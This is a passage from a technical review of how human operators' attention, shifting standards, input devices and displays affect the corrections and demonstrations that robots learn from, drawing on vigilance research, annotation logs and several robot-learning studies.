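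If an operator corrects 90% of bad stretches and 5% of sound ones at the start of a session, sensitivity (d′) is 1.28 + 1.64 = 2.9 and the criterion (c) is 0.2. If those rates fall to 70% and 2% an hour later, d′ is 0.52 + 2.05 = 2.6 and c is 0.8. Most of the drop in correct interventions comes from greater caution, because the change in criterion alone would have lowered the correction rate for bad stretches to 76%, while the change in sensitivity alone would have lowered it only to 87%.

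Other changes could also have brought hits down to 70%. The table compares them, assuming that one stretch in ten is bad.

| Operator | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Corrected stretches that were bad | Uncorrected stretches that were bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 5% | 2.9 | 0.2 | 67% | 1.2% |
| Mostly more cautious | 70% | 2% | 2.6 | 0.8 | 80% | 3.3% |
| Looks away 22% of the time | 70% | 3.9% | 2.3 | 0.6 | 67% | 3.4% |
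| Only sees errors less well | 70% | 19% | 1.4 | 0.2 | 29% | 3.9% |

Silence becomes about three times as misleading in every case, but how reliable corrections are varies widely. The more cautious operator's corrections are better evidence than before, so a learner should give them at least as much weight. The errors this operator lets pass are mostly mild, so the learner should treat silence after a slightly odd movement as "unknown". An operator who can no longer tell good behaviour from bad makes corrections that are wrong more often than right, so the learner should give them less weight or the team should end the session.

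An operator who sometimes looks away still corrects as well as ever while watching. Their corrections deserve full weight, but the absence of a correction during a lapse says nothing about whether the machine acted correctly, so a camera that tracks their gaze would be more useful than any adjustment to the labels. The calculation still gives them a lower sensitivity (d′) and a higher response criterion (c), so a summary of the whole session would wrongly suggest that they had become less perceptive and more cautious.

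Real logs rarely contain the figures needed for this calculation. Once a person takes over, nobody knows whether the robot would have failed, so researchers can't count the false alarms. They can count them when the robot follows a fixed plan, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, or when a simulator can replay the moment without the takeover.

### What causes the decline

In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory blamed the vigilance decrement on growing caution, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Psychologists have argued over the two explanations since, and Klein and Feltmate (2025) trace the argument in *The vigilance decrement*.

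In 1979 Parasuraman suggested that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and people have to compare each one with a remembered standard. In one of his experiments, people listened for a slightly louder tone in a series of tones, or for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, at 15 or 30 events per minute. Sensitivity fell over 45 minutes only in the fast loudness task. Hits and false alarms both fell in all four conditions, which is consistent with people growing more cautious.

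A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues pooled 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, including many that Parasuraman's rule would have excluded. The average effect size was 0.71, meaning that the fall was 71% as large as the typical random variation in the scores.

But most people in these experiments make hardly any false alarms, and Thomson and colleagues argue that this can make caution look like lost sensitivity. Suppose an operator makes no unnecessary corrections at the start or end of a session. Since z(0) is infinite, an analyst has to replace the false-alarm rate of zero with a small value, say 1%, to calculate d′. If hits fall from 90% to 70% over the session, the calculated d′ falls from 3.6 to 2.9. This can happen even if the operator has only become more cautious, because the false-alarm rate was already zero and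 couldn't fall with the hit rate.

To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to report words for four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in names of other animals, which are easily mistaken for targets and so produce more false alarms. When they compared only the targets with these lures, people had become more cautious but no less sensitive. Fraulini and colleagues dispute both the argument and the method, and Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson's group overlooked a large part of the literature. Other work adds a third possibility, lapses of attention. When researchers reanalysed one large data set with a method that allowed for lapses, they no longer found evidence for a fall in sensitivity but did find evidence for lapses.

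Supervising a robot resembles Parasuraman's hardest case, because the operator compares continuous movement with a remembered idea of how the task should go, so some real loss of sensitivity is plausible. I still expect caution and lapses to explain much of a fall in corrections, since they occur in a wider range of tasks.

Explanations of why people change also differ. According to resource theories, watching is hard work and uses up a limited capacity. Other theories attribute the change to boredom, with the mind wandering because the task demands so little. A third explanation is that people start out expecting too many signals and respond less as they learn how rare signals are. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation, which predicts that operators will become more cautious about correcting a robot as it improves, even when fully rested. Klein and Feltmate conclude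 that each explanation is partly true and that several processes usually operate at once.

Responses slow down over a session. In one early experiment, reaction times rose over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes and fell again after an interruption. In a more recent test, in which people stop a timer as soon as it appears, the average reaction time, its variation and the share of very late responses all increase over the session. For corrections, this means that timing bias and timing noise both grow. A learner that measures an operator's delay in the first five minutes and keeps using that value will shift later feedback by too little.

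### What annotation logs show

Annotation projects record thousands of timestamped judgements, which makes gradual changes easier to see. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to judge. They worked at their own pace through a training batch and seven main batches over about ten weeks, so this is evidence about repeated judgement, not real-time correction.

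Agreement between the three annotators fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the last. Runs of identical labels grew longer, from an average of about 1.4 to 1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7 to 1.9 in the last two batches, with the clearest increase for two of the annotators. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot.

The run lengths are weaker evidence than they appear. Labels drawn at random in the proportions of the finished data set (15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral) would form runs averaging about 1.6 labels. If the draw included only "negative" and "neutral", in equal proportions, the average would be 2. A few more political complaints in the later batches could therefore lengthen the runs even if no one lost concentration. Comparing each batch with a random shuffle of its own labels would show whether the runs were longer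 than the mix of labels explains.

The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last person's label for the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three people labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when the gap was more than a day. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time share similar energy and standards. But three people could hardly keep pace so closely on that many tweets unless they were working side by side. They couldn't see one another's labels in the software, but they may have talked. The later batches also had the longest gaps, so the effect of the gap is hard to separate from tiredness, exams and whatever else changed during the term.

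The median time per tweet fell from about 20 s in the training batch to under 9 s by the sixth main batch, and most of the drop came early, while agreement was still high. Annotators spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on those they disagreed on. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) describes the same early drop in labelling time, followed by a steady pace, and cites earlier findings that labels grow more reliable towards the end of a session. Someone who speeds up in the first few minutes is probably learning the task, so a quality check that flags fast workers would flag people who have become faster through practice.

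Some research on annotator fatigue uses simulated annotators instead of people. In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) simulated annotators whose performance worsened by 2% or 4% with fatigue. Choosing among them by past accuracy, mood and fatigue reduced labelling errors. Because Mortágua set the size of the fatigue effect, the simulation shows how much this selection method could help if fatigue works that way, but it provides no evidence that real annotators tire like this.

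### When the standard itself moves

Even an attentive person can rate the same behaviour differently at different times. This is drift, a gradual change in standards, speed or accuracy. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) looked for drift in the mouse-cursor ratings of GUIDE's 50 participants. Each person had rated a learner for 5 minutes in a bowling game and 10 minutes each in a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek.

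Ji and Chen used an image-recognition network to place similar moments of play close together on a map, then coloured each moment by its rating. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, neighbouring points did not have similar colours, which means people had rated similar moments inconsistently. One person had given very different scores to nearly identical moments at least 100 time steps apart.

The proposed reason is that people praise a learner for exploring at first and later expect progress. Ten minutes is a short time for fatigue to set in, so a rising standard is a reasonable guess. It also fits MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that ratings of a virtual dog depended on what the dog had done before. But moments that look alike may differ in ways a few images don't show, since walking into an empty corner may be sensible the first time but is pointless by the third. Some ratings may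 also have been late, or left over because the person hadn't moved the cursor. Comparing similar-looking moments only a few seconds apart would help separate drift in the ratings from this noise.

Pref-GUIDE avoids comparing ratings from different parts of the session:

1. It takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover 5 s.
2. It compares every rating in that window with every other, which gives 45 pairs.
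3. It marks the behaviour with the higher rating as preferred, or calls the pair a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale.
4. It trains a reward model r so that the probability of preferring behaviour A to behaviour B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).
5. When the person leaves, the learner keeps training on the rewards that the model predicts.

Comparison removes drift because a shift in the person's standard affects both ratings in a pair almost equally. Suppose a person's ratings of the same behaviour fall by 0.5 over ten minutes, on a scale from −1 to 1. At a steady rate, they fall by only about 0.004 in 5 s, far less than the 0.1 threshold for a tie.

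This method doesn't correct for delay. If the ratings trail the behaviour by a second more than the system assumes, the comparisons around each change of behaviour may be reversed. It also can't detect inattention. When a distracted rater stops moving the cursor, all 45 pairs become ties, and the model learns that everything in those 5 s was equally good.

Ji and Chen tested Pref-GUIDE by continuing to train each learner without its human, for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the other games. With ratings from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, Pref-GUIDE outperformed GUIDE's original model, which predicts the ratings directly, in all three games. It did worse without the short windows or the allowance for ties. But with ratings from all 50 people, it fell slightly behind GUIDE in the treasure hunt.

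A second version has the 50 people's reward models vote on each pair and uses the share of votes as the label. It performed best in every game, with either group of people, and beat an expert-designed reward in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. Voting can average out differences between people as well as leftover noise in their ratings, so its success is weak evidence about drift. It also requires many people to rate the same task, so a team with one robot and two operators can't use it.

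### Breaks and planted errors

Comparing ratings within short windows can compensate for a moving standard, but it can't recover errors that the operator never noticed. Breaks can prevent some of those misses. Mackworth's participants needed breaks as long as the time they had spent watching, which would halve the data a team could collect. Shorter pauses may be enough. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched for double steps on a clock while also responding to flashes of light. Pausing for 30 seconds every 5 minutes greatly reduced both the missed steps and the slowing of responses, and took up less than a tenth of the session. Many robot tasks already contain such pauses because someone has to put the objects back between attempts.

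A team that plants errors to measure reaction delay could also use them to keep operators alert. Planted errors make failures more common, which should help operators notice them, and the benefit may last. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, several studies found that people who trained with frequent signals detected more of them later, even after the signals became rare. A session could therefore open with a few minutes of frequent planted errors.

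A team can also measure the hit rate with planted errors, but it needs many of them. Suppose an operator catches 90% of errors in the first half-hour and 70% in the second. With 20 planted errors in each half-hour, the difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. With 50, it is about 2.6 times, but the team would have to plant an error every 36 seconds. A team would do better to plant a few per session and pool the results over many sessions.

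Frequent errors make people less cautious, so they will probably make more unnecessary corrections. An operator who knows that some failures are planted may stop treating real ones as urgent. The learner's training data must also exclude the stretches with planted failures.

### Letting the machine ask for help

Another approach is machine-gated learning, in which the operator doesn't have to watch the robot because the robot decides when to call for help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) proposes a method called AIM, which uses earlier takeovers to learn when to call.

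The expert first supervises two runs in the usual way. AIM then trains a neural network to score the robot's actions. The target is −1 for an action the expert took, and +1 for the robot's own choice in the same situation if it differs enough from the expert's. Another training term spreads high scores back to the steps that led up to them, so that the robot can request help before it makes the mistake. The robot requests help when an action's score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores from its own recorded situations. The expert then stays in control until the robot's proposed actions are close to the expert's.

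Older methods request help from the expert when several copies of the policy disagree. Cai and colleagues show that these methods can miss a sudden danger and may keep requesting help in situations the robot can already handle. They compared the methods in a driving simulator, giving each 2,000 steps of the expert's attention.

| Method | Who decides on a takeover | Expert actions recorded | Success rate |
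|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Expert | About 900 | 61% |
| PVP | Expert | About 400 | 62% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | Robot | 2,000 | 60% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | Robot | 2,000 | 58% |
| AIM | Robot | 1,900 | 82% |

The expert itself succeeded 84% of the time. AIM's advantage over HG-DAgger depends partly on counting a step of watching the same as a step of driving, which left HG-DAgger with half as many expert actions to learn from. Counting them equally is defensible because watching is tiring, but nobody has shown that the two are equally demanding. The comparison with Thrifty-DAgger is cleaner because both methods had about the same number of expert actions. AIM's gain there must have come from better-timed requests to the expert or more efficient training on the responses.

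However, the expert was a neural network that answered every call within one step and could not get bored. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no tests with people. The experiment shows that AIM needs fewer steps of supervision, but not that it makes the work less tiring or that a person could respond in time.

Research on partly automated cars suggests that response time is a serious problem. A driver who has been doing something else has to look up, work out what is happening and decide what to do before taking useful control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when nothing was urgent. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and those with another task were slower and varied more in their times.

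A meta-analysis of 129 studies, *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), found that people took over sooner when the situation was urgent and when they had already done so in the same experiment. They took longer when they were holding a device or looking at another task. Conditions with a longer average takeover time also had a wider spread. Distraction therefore makes takeover times more variable as well as longer, and a system designed for the average driver will give many others too little time.

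If an operator needs 3 s to respond and a robot makes a decision every 0.2 s, the robot will make 15 more decisions between requesting help and getting it. Machine gating is fairly safe for a robot arm, which can usually stop and wait. A car in traffic can't, so it would need to request help at least 3 s ahead, and considerably earlier for slow responders. AIM's training includes a term that spreads scores backwards to give advance notice, and success fell to 57% without it. Cai and colleagues don't report how many seconds of warning the term gives.

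An operator who waits to be called also can't catch errors that the robot doesn't detect. AIM learns its scores from situations in which the expert took control, so it may be wrong with high confidence in unfamiliar situations. Occasional spot checks would catch some of these errors. They would also provide examples in which the operator was known to be watching and didn't intervene.

The log needs to record which takeovers the robot requested. In those, reaction delay is measured from the request and doesn't show how much error the operator would have tolerated. The operator may also spend the first second or two of control working out what is happening, and a learner that copies every action after the switch would copy that hesitation too.

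## How input devices and displays shape a correction

An alert operator with a fast video link can still record a motion they didn't mean to make. If a joystick controls only one motion at a time, an operator who wants a gripper to turn while it moves left will move it left first and then turn it. Interface distortion is the difference between the motion a person intends and the motion the system records. Like timing bias, it doesn't go away when the same device records more data.

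### From intention to recorded motion

Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, describe the effect of a device as

(s, a) ∼ φ(π_H(s), ρ)

Here s is a recorded situation, a is the recorded action, π_H(s) is what the person would do with direct control of the robot, φ is how the device changes that action, and ρ is how the robot and its surroundings respond. A learner that copies a therefore reproduces the device's effects along with the person's choices. For example, joysticks make straight lines easy, so people who use them tend to record straight lines.

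Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, measured such effects for a sip-and-puff device, a straw that lets people with severe motor impairments steer a machine with their breath. Its four inputs are a soft sip, a hard sip, a soft puff and a hard puff. Ten people took two tests. In the first, they saw a motion and had to choose the input that produces it, which showed how well they knew the mapping. In the second, they had to produce a named input, such as "soft puff", which showed how often the device registered a different one.

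Even a low error rate matters when one input is much rarer than another. Suppose a soft puff moves the robot, a hard puff switches the control to a different direction, and the device mistakes each for the other 10% of the time. If a person intends 90 soft puffs and 10 hard ones, the device registers 9 of the soft puffs and 9 of the hard ones as hard, so half of the switches in the log are accidental.

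In a pilot test, Gopinath and colleagues also gave a joystick and a head-operated control the same mapping as the sip-and-puff device. Performance with both got worse, and people began to use all three devices in similar ways. The distortion therefore seems to come more from how a device maps inputs to motions than from its physical form.

| Source of distortion | What the operator does | What the log shows |
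|---|---|---|
| Too few control axes | Moves in one direction, or one body part, at a time | A motion in steps |
| Mode switching | Stops to change what the control moves | Pauses, and movements of the wrong part |
| Awkward mapping | Translates the motion into an unfamiliar hand movement | False starts and wrong rotations |
| Missing touch | Presses too hard or not hard enough | Large forces and repeated adjustments |
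| Poor view | Misjudges distance, or acts on something the robot can't see | Misses, and actions without a visible reason |
| Bodily effort | Corrects less, or later | Small or late corrections |

### One control for many parts

A two-armed robot on a wheeled base has more parts to control than its operator has hands. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, from AgiBot's Maniformer team, compares three ways of controlling such a robot. In the first, the operator steered everything with two hand controllers, switching them between body parts. In the second, software moved the waist to suit the hands. The third also used the operator's headset to steer the base and head. The table gives the median time over 30 trials.

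| Task | Hand controllers only | Automatic waist | Automatic waist, headset for base and head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick an item off the floor and put it on a table behind the robot | 35.7 s | 26.7 s | 16.7 s |
| Wipe two areas of a table | 27.0 s | 19.3 s | 15.3 s |

Giving the parts separate channels cut the time by 53% in the first task and 43% in the second. Operators need practice to use the channels at the same time. In the team's logs, novices tend to move one part after another, while experienced operators overlap the movements. After collecting data for five to seven weeks, six people produced about 2 to 4.5 times as many successful items per hour as they had at first.

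The team didn't train policies on these recordings, so the experiment measures only the operator's time. The team's detour experiment, described earlier, suggests that a policy would copy at least some of the wasted motion. The problem may be worse in takeovers than in full demonstrations. If the base and the arm are both going wrong, an operator with one control has to leave one still while correcting the other, and a learner may treat that pause as part of the correction.

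### Steering by position or by speed

A handheld virtual-reality (VR) controller usually controls the gripper's position, so the gripper moves as far as the hand does, or a fixed multiple of that distance. A SpaceMouse controls the gripper's speed, which increases the further the operator pushes the knob. If the SpaceMouse has a top speed of 10 cm/s and the gripper is 6 cm off course, the correction takes at least 0.6 s, even in an emergency. The log records the same 10 cm/s whether the operator was in a mild hurry or trying to snatch the gripper away from a glass.

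In *Static Is Not Enough*, Zhou, Hou and Baraka (2026) had 25 people steer a robot arm with both devices. Most had little or no experience with robots. Two tasks were static, meaning they could be done in slow, separate steps, and two were dynamic, requiring one continuous motion. People had up to five attempts at each task and stopped after their first success.

| | VR controller | SpaceMouse |
|---|---|---|
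| Success, first static task | 94.0% | 84.0% |
| Success, second static task | 77.7% | 76.7% |
| Success, flipping an object in a pan | 31.2% | 0% |
| Success, pulling paper from under a bottle | 50.9% | 33.3% |
| Usability (0 to 100, higher is better) | 79.1 | 40.5 |
| Workload (1 to 7, lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.91 |

The differences in success were statistically significant only for the dynamic tasks. Flipping the object takes a sudden turn of the wrist, which the VR controller passes on to the robot but the SpaceMouse smooths into a uniform movement. However, when people used the VR controller to pull the paper, they often moved so abruptly that the robot reached its speed limit and stopped.

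Everyone used the VR controller first, for safety. Zhou and colleagues note that people may have been tired by the time they reached the SpaceMouse. But they had also practised every task by then, so the order probably doesn't explain why nobody flipped the object with the SpaceMouse in as many as 125 attempts.

The researchers conclude that the VR controller gives higher-quality demonstrations, but they recorded no trajectories and trained no policies. They showed only that people succeed sooner and faster with it. For a slow correction, such as shifting a cup slightly before the gripper closes, the two devices may work equally well. An urgent correction is more like the dynamic tasks.

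### Moving the arm by hand

In kinesthetic teaching, the person holds a passive robot arm and moves it through the task. Li and colleagues compared this with a VR controller and a SpaceMouse, and trained policies on the demonstrations. The tasks were to open a drawer, turn a glass upside down and put it somewhere else, and press the pump of a hand-sanitizer bottle. To keep personal style out of the comparison, they used one demonstrator who had practised equally with all three methods. This person recorded 100 demonstrations per method for each task, switching methods every ten. The researchers then tested each policy in 20 trials.

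Moving the arm by hand produced the best policies for the drawer and the glass, by a wide margin for the drawer. The demonstrator also acted more consistently in these recordings, doing much the same thing whenever the arm was in a similar position. Recordings made with the other two devices covered a wider range of positions, which can also help a learner.

Kinesthetic teaching did badly for the sanitizer because of how the demonstrations were recorded. While a person moves a passive arm, the log contains positions but no commands. Li and colleagues got the commands by resetting the scene and having the robot replay the recorded positions under its own power, which also kept the person's hand out of the camera images. This replay works in free space but fails when the robot has to press on something.

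Suppose the person pressed the pump 2 cm down, where it pushes back with 20 N. The recording gives the position accurately but leaves out the force. The robot's controller acts like a spring that pulls the arm towards its target with 10 N for every centimetre of distance, so the robot needs a target of 4 cm to hold the pump at 2 cm. If its target is the recorded 2 cm and the pump's resistance grows in proportion to depth, the arm stops at 1 cm, where both push with 10 N.

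Li and colleagues had no force sensor, so they replayed the motion a second time with an added push to make up for the shortfall. This completed the task, but the commands were jerky and the policy trained on them performed poorly. The method might have done much better with a force sensor.

Twelve students, six of them experts in training robots, also tried all three methods. They needed less practice to feel confident moving the arm by hand, and found it less frustrating and less mentally demanding. But they rated it the most physically demanding, and most of them would choose another method to collect a large amount of data.

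The researchers therefore suggest mixing a few kinesthetic demonstrations with more from a VR controller. They report that the best mixtures raised success by an average of 20% over data from one method. With 100 demonstrations of the glass task, training on the mixture gave a 75% success rate, compared with 70% for kinesthetic data alone, a difference of one trial in 20. For that task, the better reason to mix is that it saves effort without an obvious loss in performance.

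All of this concerns complete demonstrations, whereas in a takeover the operator may first have to match the control's position to the robot's. *I3L* (2026) describes motorised control arms that follow the policy's commands while the robot works on its own. Touching one triggers a sensor that switches control to the operator, who can then start correcting with the first movement, without having to find a button.

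### Contact that the operator can't feel

An operator who steers a robot from a distance usually can't feel what it touches. This causes trouble when the robot follows position commands stiffly. For example, a door handle travels along an arc, and if the operator's hand strays outside it, a stiff robot pulls against the hinge. A compliant robot gives way, so a small command error causes only a small force.

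The Maniformer team had experienced operators perform four tasks under stiff position control and under compliant control, which it calls force control. They made 30 attempts at each task under each type of control. The forces in the table come from representative attempts and aren't averages.

| Task | Success, position control | Success, force control | Peak force, position control | Peak force, force control |
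|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks | 100% | 100% | 11 N | 12 N |
| Open a door | 83% | 100% | 121 N | 35 N |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 80% | 100% | 94 N | 29 N |
| Carry a box with two hands | 87% | 100% | 73 N left, 85 N right | 33 N left, 26 N right |

The difference for the box could be chance, with only 30 attempts each. But across the three tasks with sustained contact, position control failed in 15 of 90 attempts and force control never failed, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. By the team's count, tasks that clearly need compliance make up 18.5% of its 207,000 hours of recordings.

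What gets logged matters more when a robot is compliant, because its actual position can be further from the commanded one. The distance between the two depends on the contact force, so a log that keeps only the actual positions loses information about that force, as happened with the sanitizer pump.

### When the operator knows more than the robot

A poor view can make an operator clumsy, but a good view can cause a different problem if the operator acts on something the robot's cameras don't show. The recorded motion is then exactly what the operator intended, but the learner can't infer the reason for it.

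The Maniformer team tested this with a block that lay outside the robot's first camera view. The robot had to pick it up with the nearer hand. Operators recorded demonstrations in three ways, and the team trained a policy on each set and ran it 30 times.

| How the operator chose the arm | Policy chose the correct arm | Policy picked and placed the block |
|---|---|---|
| Stood in the room and could see the block | 50% | 33% |
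| Saw only the robot's view, but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Saw only the robot's view and had the robot lean over to look first | 100% | 60% |

The first two policies effectively chose an arm at random. Giving the operator the same view as the robot made hardly any difference while the operator still knew in advance which arm to use. The demonstrations became useful only when the robot's camera recorded the block before the operator chose an arm. More demonstrations of the first two kinds wouldn't have helped, because none of them showed the block before the choice.

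The gain seems to come entirely from choosing the correct arm. If a policy could succeed only with that arm, the three policies completed the task in 10 of 15 (67%), 12 of 16 (75%) and 18 of 30 (60%) of the trials where they chose it. There is therefore no sign that searching first helped the policies handle the block.

Someone who supervises a robot from a few steps away may often correct it for reasons that its camera doesn't capture. For example, they might see a cup behind a box and steer the robot around the cup, while the camera shows only the box. The robot may then learn to avoid boxes. An operator who sees the scene through the robot's cameras is less likely to make such a correction, but will also miss some errors that a bystander would catch.

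A VR headset makes searching natural because the robot's camera can follow the operator's head. But people tolerate headsets for less time than screens. In the team's tests, discomfort began after an average of 62 minutes with a flat screen, 63 minutes with a 3D screen and 19 minutes with a headset. Each device had nine sessions, but the averages exclude four that the team treated as outliers, two with the 3D screen (17 and 25 minutes) and two with the headset (3 and 8 minutes).

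All four excluded sessions were short, so leaving them out raised the averages. With them included, sessions averaged 54 minutes on the 3D screen and 16 with the headset. The headset does much worse either way, but the 3D screen no longer looks quite as comfortable as the flat one. For long sessions, the team suggests showing the robot's camera views on an ordinary screen, so that the operator sees only what the robot records, without having to wear anything.

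### What a push teaches by accident

Pushing the robot itself avoids some of these problems, because the person feels the contact and the arm moves the way they push it. But people still disturb one aspect of the motion while correcting another, for example by tilting a cup as they push it closer to the table.

Losey and colleagues describe how a learner turns a push into new weights for the features of a task, such as the cup's height and angle:

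1. The robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push and treats the bent path as the one the person wanted.
2. It adds up each feature along the old path and the bent one, and takes the difference, ΔΦ.
3. It changes the weights by θ ← θ + αΔΦ, where α sets the size of the step.
4. It plans the rest of the motion with the new weights.

Suppose the push raises "close to the table" by 0.30 and "tilted" by 0.12, with both features on the same scale. The learner then raises the weights of both, and the robot starts tilting the cup because its learned objective now rewards tilting. The person has to push again to undo this.

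In *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2018) proposed changing only one weight per push. The learner keeps the feature that changed most and treats the changes in the others as zero. In the example, it learns about the table and ignores the tilt, which the person can still correct with a later push.

The rule works only if the feature the person meant to correct changes the most. If the arm twisted so much that the tilt changed by 0.35, the learner would raise the weight on tilting and learn nothing about the table. The original method would have learned about both.

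Losey and colleagues first tested the original rule and the one-feature rule with simulated people. The rules did equally well when the simulated person pushed perfectly. When the person also tended to accidentally pull the robot towards their own body, they had to correct it during an average of 5.24 time steps with the original rule and 3.56 with the one-feature rule.

Twelve people then corrected a real robot arm with seven joints. In one task, the robot carried a cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. With the one-feature rule, fewer pushes changed a weight in the wrong direction in both tasks. When both features needed correcting, the robot's final weights were also closer to the right ones.

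When only the height needed correcting, the one-feature rule protected the angle, which was already right. But it learned the height less accurately than the original rule, probably because some pushes changed the angle more than the height and so did not update the height's weight. People spent about the same amount of time and force on their corrections with either rule.

Participants knew which rule the robot was using and how it worked, so some may have deliberately pushed in a way that suited it. The benefit might be smaller with untrained people, who wouldn't know to do this.

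Both rules also assume that the robot already has a feature for whatever the person cares about. If someone pushes the arm away from a sleeping cat and the robot has no feature for cats, it will attribute the push to a feature it does have, such as height or angle. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) have the robot learn less from a push that none of its features explains well. This reduced unintended learning in a user study.

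Effort also affects how people push a robot. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, put a handle on a robot arm so that people could push it while the policy kept running. The arm resists with about 1,000 N per metre, so holding it 1 cm off its path takes 10 N, roughly the weight of a 1 kg bag, and 5 cm takes 50 N. The researchers wanted gentle corrections that stayed close to what the policy would do. But because larger pushes take more effort, a learner shouldn't take a small push to mean that the person wanted only a small change. People may also delay corrections to save effort, as they may have done with Wang and colleagues' arm.

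The handle's unusually complete log contains the policy's commands, the person's changes to them and the contact force. The operator holds down a key to mark when the correction starts and ends. Without such a record, the arm's position while a person guides it doesn't show what the robot would need to do alone. With 50 correction episodes per task, the method raised success by more than 50% in flipping up books on a shelf and fitting a belt around pulleys. This gain can't be attributed to the log alone, because Xu and colleagues also designed a new learner that uses the force data.

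Software between the person and the log can add motion that the person did not input. In *FlowCorrect* (2026), an operator nudges the robot with a VR controller, and the nudge fades gradually after they release the button. This makes the robot move smoothly, but the recorded correction lasts longer than the person's input. To infer when the person was satisfied, a learner also needs the time of the release.

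### Telling operators how they did

The remedies so far change the device, the log or the learner. Another remedy is to help operators work around the device's faults. Operators often can't see these faults, because an attempt can succeed even when the arm stalls, jerks or runs close to its joint limits.

In *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026) built a system that reviews every attempt. A model that interprets images estimates how far the task has progressed every 2.5 s. Other software measures jerkiness, stalling, needless opening and closing of the gripper, and commands near the limits of their range. A language model then combines the results into advice, such as grasping an object at its far edge so the other hand has room to take it.

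On 100 recorded attempts with a humanoid robot, the system caught 24 of 28 failures and wrongly flagged two successes. It was less reliable when something blocked the camera's view. This test covers outright failures, many of which an operator would notice without help. For successful but clumsy attempts, the researchers report only that the system's comments mostly agreed with an expert's. A review took 43 s after the attempt, or about 20 s if it started while the operator was still working. An expert needed 15 s.

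Three novices then tried the system in a pilot study. The table shows how often each succeeded.

| | Packing an object into a box | Passing an object between hands and into a bin |
|---|---|---|
| Operator 1 | 93%, with feedback | 67%, without feedback |
| Operator 2 | Did not take part | 53%, without feedback |
| Operator 3 | 80%, with feedback | 87%, with feedback |

Operator 3 did best on the second task, but may have been more skilled at it. Comparing each operator's results across the two tasks gives slightly better evidence about feedback. Operator 1 did much worse on the second task, which they did without feedback. Operator 3, who had feedback on both, did a little better on the second task, so it wasn't harder for everyone.

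That is still a comparison of two people. An attempt with three or fewer errors counted as a success, and the system that gave the advice also counted the errors. Operators could therefore improve their scores by learning what the system counts as an error. Training a policy on each operator's recordings would show whether the advice produces better data, but the researchers haven't done this yet.

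### Motions at the press of a button

Some motions are hard to make through any of these devices. People struggle to hold an exact angle while moving a hand, to return to precisely the same viewpoint, or to turn a wrist through several full circles. Robots can do all three easily. Van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Imitation Learning*, let the operator call up short automated motions with a button, a menu or a spoken command. There are four kinds:

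- An axis lock keeps chosen directions or angles fixed while the operator controls the rest.
- A waypoint moves the arm to a preset position, for example to bring the work back into the camera's view.
- An anchor stores the arm's present position so that a later motion can refer to it.
- A routine carries out a fixed sequence, such as unscrewing a cap.

An axis lock could prevent the accidental tilt in the cup example. The operator would lock the cup's angle and then lower the arm, so the learner wouldn't have to infer whether the tilt was intentional.

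The log records each press, and the policy learns to trigger the same motions. At every step, it predicts an ordinary movement and a value for each automated motion. When a motion's value exceeds a threshold, that motion takes over until it finishes.

To test the idea, the researchers took existing human demonstrations of two simulated tasks and replaced part of each with an automated motion. They then trained policies with and without the ability to trigger that motion, and ran each kind 1,500 times.

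| Task | Original demonstrations | Automated motion in the data, no trigger | Automated motion with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a square nut on a peg | 37% | 30% | 53% |
| Put a mug in a drawer | 20% | 24% | 32% |

The middle column shows that a cleaner demonstration doesn't always make a better policy. In the nut task, the policy's only input was the image from a camera on the robot's wrist. The automated motion depended on the arm's exact position, which the policy didn't receive, so it couldn't reproduce the motion well. It did better when it only had to learn when to call the motion.

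The policy often triggered the automated motions incorrectly. In the nut task, it started the motion before it was holding the nut in 163 of the 1,500 trials, and chose the wrong waypoint in 219. In the mug task, it carried an empty gripper to the drawer 106 times and failed every time. The researchers had also chosen suitable moments for the automated motions in hindsight. An operator pressing a button in real time would sometimes press too early or too late, and the policy would learn from those presses.

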